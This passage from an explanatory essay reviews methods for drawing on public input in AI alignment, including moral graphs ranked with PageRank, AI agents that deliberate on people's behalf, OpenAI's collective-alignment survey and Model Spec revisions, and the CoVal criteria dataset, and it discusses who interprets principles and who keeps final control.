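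The team used PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, to find the best value for each context. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other high-scoring values. Suppose participants judge value A wiser than three others, and D wiser than A. Three arrows lead to A and one leads to D, but with the algorithm's usual settings D scores 13% higher because it receives most of A's score.

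This method still aggregates votes, and it shares a defect with the Borda count. The order of two options can depend on which others are included. For example, if participants judge A wiser than seven other values instead of three, A scores slightly higher than D, although nobody has changed their mind about A and D.

#### How good is the evidence?

About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position. They rated the process higher on every relevant question than similar samples rated exercises like Huang and colleagues'. There was also some sign that the graph gives weight to experience. "Informed Autonomy", the value mentioned most often by women who had considered an abortion, rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but fell slightly when the team just counted votes. This is encouraging, though it is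 only one value on one question.

The near-absence of conflict is harder to interpret. The graph contained only one small cycle, even on abortion. But the researchers designed the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may reflect how persuasively GPT-4 writes. They acknowledge that the model could introduce bias. Showing other participants equally persuasive stories in which people move in the opposite direction would be a useful test.

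The cards may also be too vague. Participants chose cards written for a different request about as often (38.3% of the time) as cards written for the one in front of them (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalize to new situations, but the cards may have been too general to distinguish between situations.

In principle, training on a moral graph works much like Constitutional AI. The developer identifies the context of each message, retrieves the value ranked highest for that context, and has people or a model judge which answer fits that value better. The 2024 study stopped before training a model this way, so it provides no evidence about how such a model would behave.

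### Sending an agent to deliberate

Voting on statements doesn't let people hear one another's reasons, and few people have time to discuss every policy that affects them. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could deliberate for them. Each agent interviews a person about their views, then argues for those views in a text discussion with other people's agents while another model drafts the policy.

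In a first test, the agents represented simulated people and wrote rules for governing swarms of AI agents. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. When the researchers then made the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities, such as limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data, the agents disagreed. Real people might have been harder to satisfy, but the results suggest that people can agree on a written policy and still disagree when they have to favor one priority over another.

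The main experiment, published in November 2026, used the budget task with 746 people recruited to resemble the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and politics. Everyone tried three processes in a random order and rated their satisfaction with each on a scale from 1 to 10. On average, they gave 7.6 to joining a discussion with four AI agents, 6.9 to having an agent represent them, and 6.1 to having a single AI model interview them and write the budget alone.

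Anthis and colleagues report that being represented by an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and taking part directly, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. This table shows that the 68% is the most favourable of three possible figures. Its middle columns give the advantage over the single model in standard deviations.

| Measure | Represented by an agent | Taking part directly | Share of the gap recovered |
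|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Comparison of all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction ratings during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

People who took part directly also talked to AI agents, so the study doesn't show how agents compare with a citizens' assembly. Participants split evenly on whether they would prefer an agent or a discussion with other people. Most felt their agent had represented them accurately, though one wrote that theirs had been "steamrolled".

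More seriously, some agents had more influence than others. In 5,947 discussions between agents representing simulated people, the final budget was closer to a person's wishes if they had told their agent to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state its preferences in numbers. Speaking later also helped. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least. Emphasizing logic over personal stories made no significant difference.

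People represented by agents can gain by instructing them well, just as raters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. That favours those who understand the system or can afford a better model. In the experiment with real people, those whose agents were less cooperative liked being represented more, so many users might choose aggressive agents if they could. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent can speak, but they haven't tested this. They recommend using agents to extend human participation, not to replace it.

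### What OpenAI did with the public's views

All of these were research projects, but OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to use public input to revise the Model Spec, a document the company trains its models to follow. In August 2025 OpenAI reported the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All participants had to be able to read English.

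Without reading the Spec, each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might differ, and explained their rankings. OpenAI had a model write three of the answers to represent different opinions, which avoids near-identical candidates. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same answers according to the Spec. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time, most of all on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

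The 80% agreement is weak evidence for the Spec. OpenAI notes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the document, so some of the agreement may be unrelated to the Spec's content. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would show how much.

To turn the disagreements into proposals, a researcher read through the responses while a reasoning model searched them automatically. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want a chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated search missed. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals. Two summaries of the announcement, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), give the same account of the main outcomes:

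| Proposal | Decision |
|---|---|
| Make clear that persuasive political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever the politician, party or campaign, if it doesn't manipulate particular groups | Adopted |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted, because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred, pending research and safeguards |

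The adopted change clarified an existing policy. On the two subjects where participants wanted the models to behave differently, OpenAI rejected or postponed the change. Tailored political messages do warrant caution. A participant can easily find one such message harmless, but the danger comes from someone sending millions of them. OpenAI acknowledges that its survey asked about individual answers and didn't capture such effects. That is a reason to overrule participants, but also to ask them a better question that explains the risks.

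About seven weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would allow erotica in ChatGPT after all. Chief executive Sam Altman defended the decision by saying the company is "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The survey results had not changed between August and October, so the timing depended on the company's judgement.

#### The reasons behind the rankings

The same survey also asked people what a good answer to each prompt should do or avoid, and *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published the results. The full dataset has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, with participants' ratings of how much each matters. These criteria and ratings are much more informative than a ranking because readers can see where people disagree. On a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for instance, one criterion was to leave out moral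 or religious commentary unless asked, and another was to include relevant Islamic context.

Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt. For the Senegal question, it omits both of those criteria. They acknowledge that this version often reflects the participants' dominant views. When 982 people ranked new answers, the shorter version predicted their combined ranking as well as the full one did, getting about three quarters of pairs right. But this test can't measure the value of the missing criteria, because a combined ranking also favours the dominant views. Both versions predicted individuals' choices only a little over 60% of the time.

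### Who interprets the principles?

Even a precise principle needs interpretation. Caputo compares models to judges, who appeal to values such as justice when rules and precedents leave more than one option open. For a model, those values come from its training. OpenAI gives the example of a line in the Spec about generally fulfilling requests from any point on the spectrum of opinion. Models could produce quite different rankings depending on how they interpret that line. When OpenAI tests whether its models comply with the Spec, it gives the grading model a short note on what matters in each prompt. The Spec should be enough in theory, but the notes make the grading more accurate.

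Human raters often interpret their instructions badly too, but a thousand raters will interpret a word such as "respectful" in many different ways, and some of their differences will cancel out. A single judge model applies much the same interpretation to every comparison, so any bias it has affects all of them. Reward models keep some of the leanings of the language models that developers build them from, and a judge model may well do the same. A developer could check for this by having several different models apply the same constitution and asking the people who chose its principles to settle any disagreements.

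Concrete examples make written principles less open to interpretation. The Model Spec contains pairs of good and bad answers to hard prompts, such as a request for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The good answer provides the plan, and the bad one begins by questioning the ethics of the business. Someone who disagrees with that choice can say exactly what they object to, which would be impossible if the policy existed only as a pattern in raters' choices. OpenAI similarly argues that publishing the Spec lets outsiders tell whether an unwelcome behaviour is a mistake or a deliberate policy. This transparency is the strongest advantage of written principles over comparisons, and it doesn't depend on who wrote them.

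### The company's final say

The public has an advisory role in the process OpenAI described in March 2026 for revising the Spec. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group of staff from different departments approves the final text. OpenAI says it has made many changes in response to public feedback, including feedback from efforts to gather democratic input. But it also said in 2025 that it was less likely to adopt a proposal from the public the higher the rule stood in the Spec's hierarchy, so the rules that users can't override are the hardest for the public to change.

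Anthropic's constitution is central to training its current models, but that doesn't give the public control over the constitution's contents. Huang and colleagues say their method covers only the principles for training, not a company's other decisions or how it is governed.

Letting a survey decide everything would be unwise. A majority could vote to remove a protection that a minority depends on, and most participants can't assess whether a rule would help somebody build a weapon. According to OpenAI, one team in its earlier grant programme on democratic input found that majority voting produced results that a small group with strong views firmly rejected. The company may also bear legal responsibility for what its models do.

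There are many options between an advisory survey and a public veto, however. A company could commit in advance to adopting the result on a defined set of questions, such as how a chatbot should handle requests for political persuasion, as long as the result stays within published safety limits. It could show participants the final wording before adopting it, which OpenAI didn't do in 2025. And it could have an independent body judge whether the safety limits really justify a refusal to adopt a result. Without such commitments, a company can adopt only the public principles that suit it.
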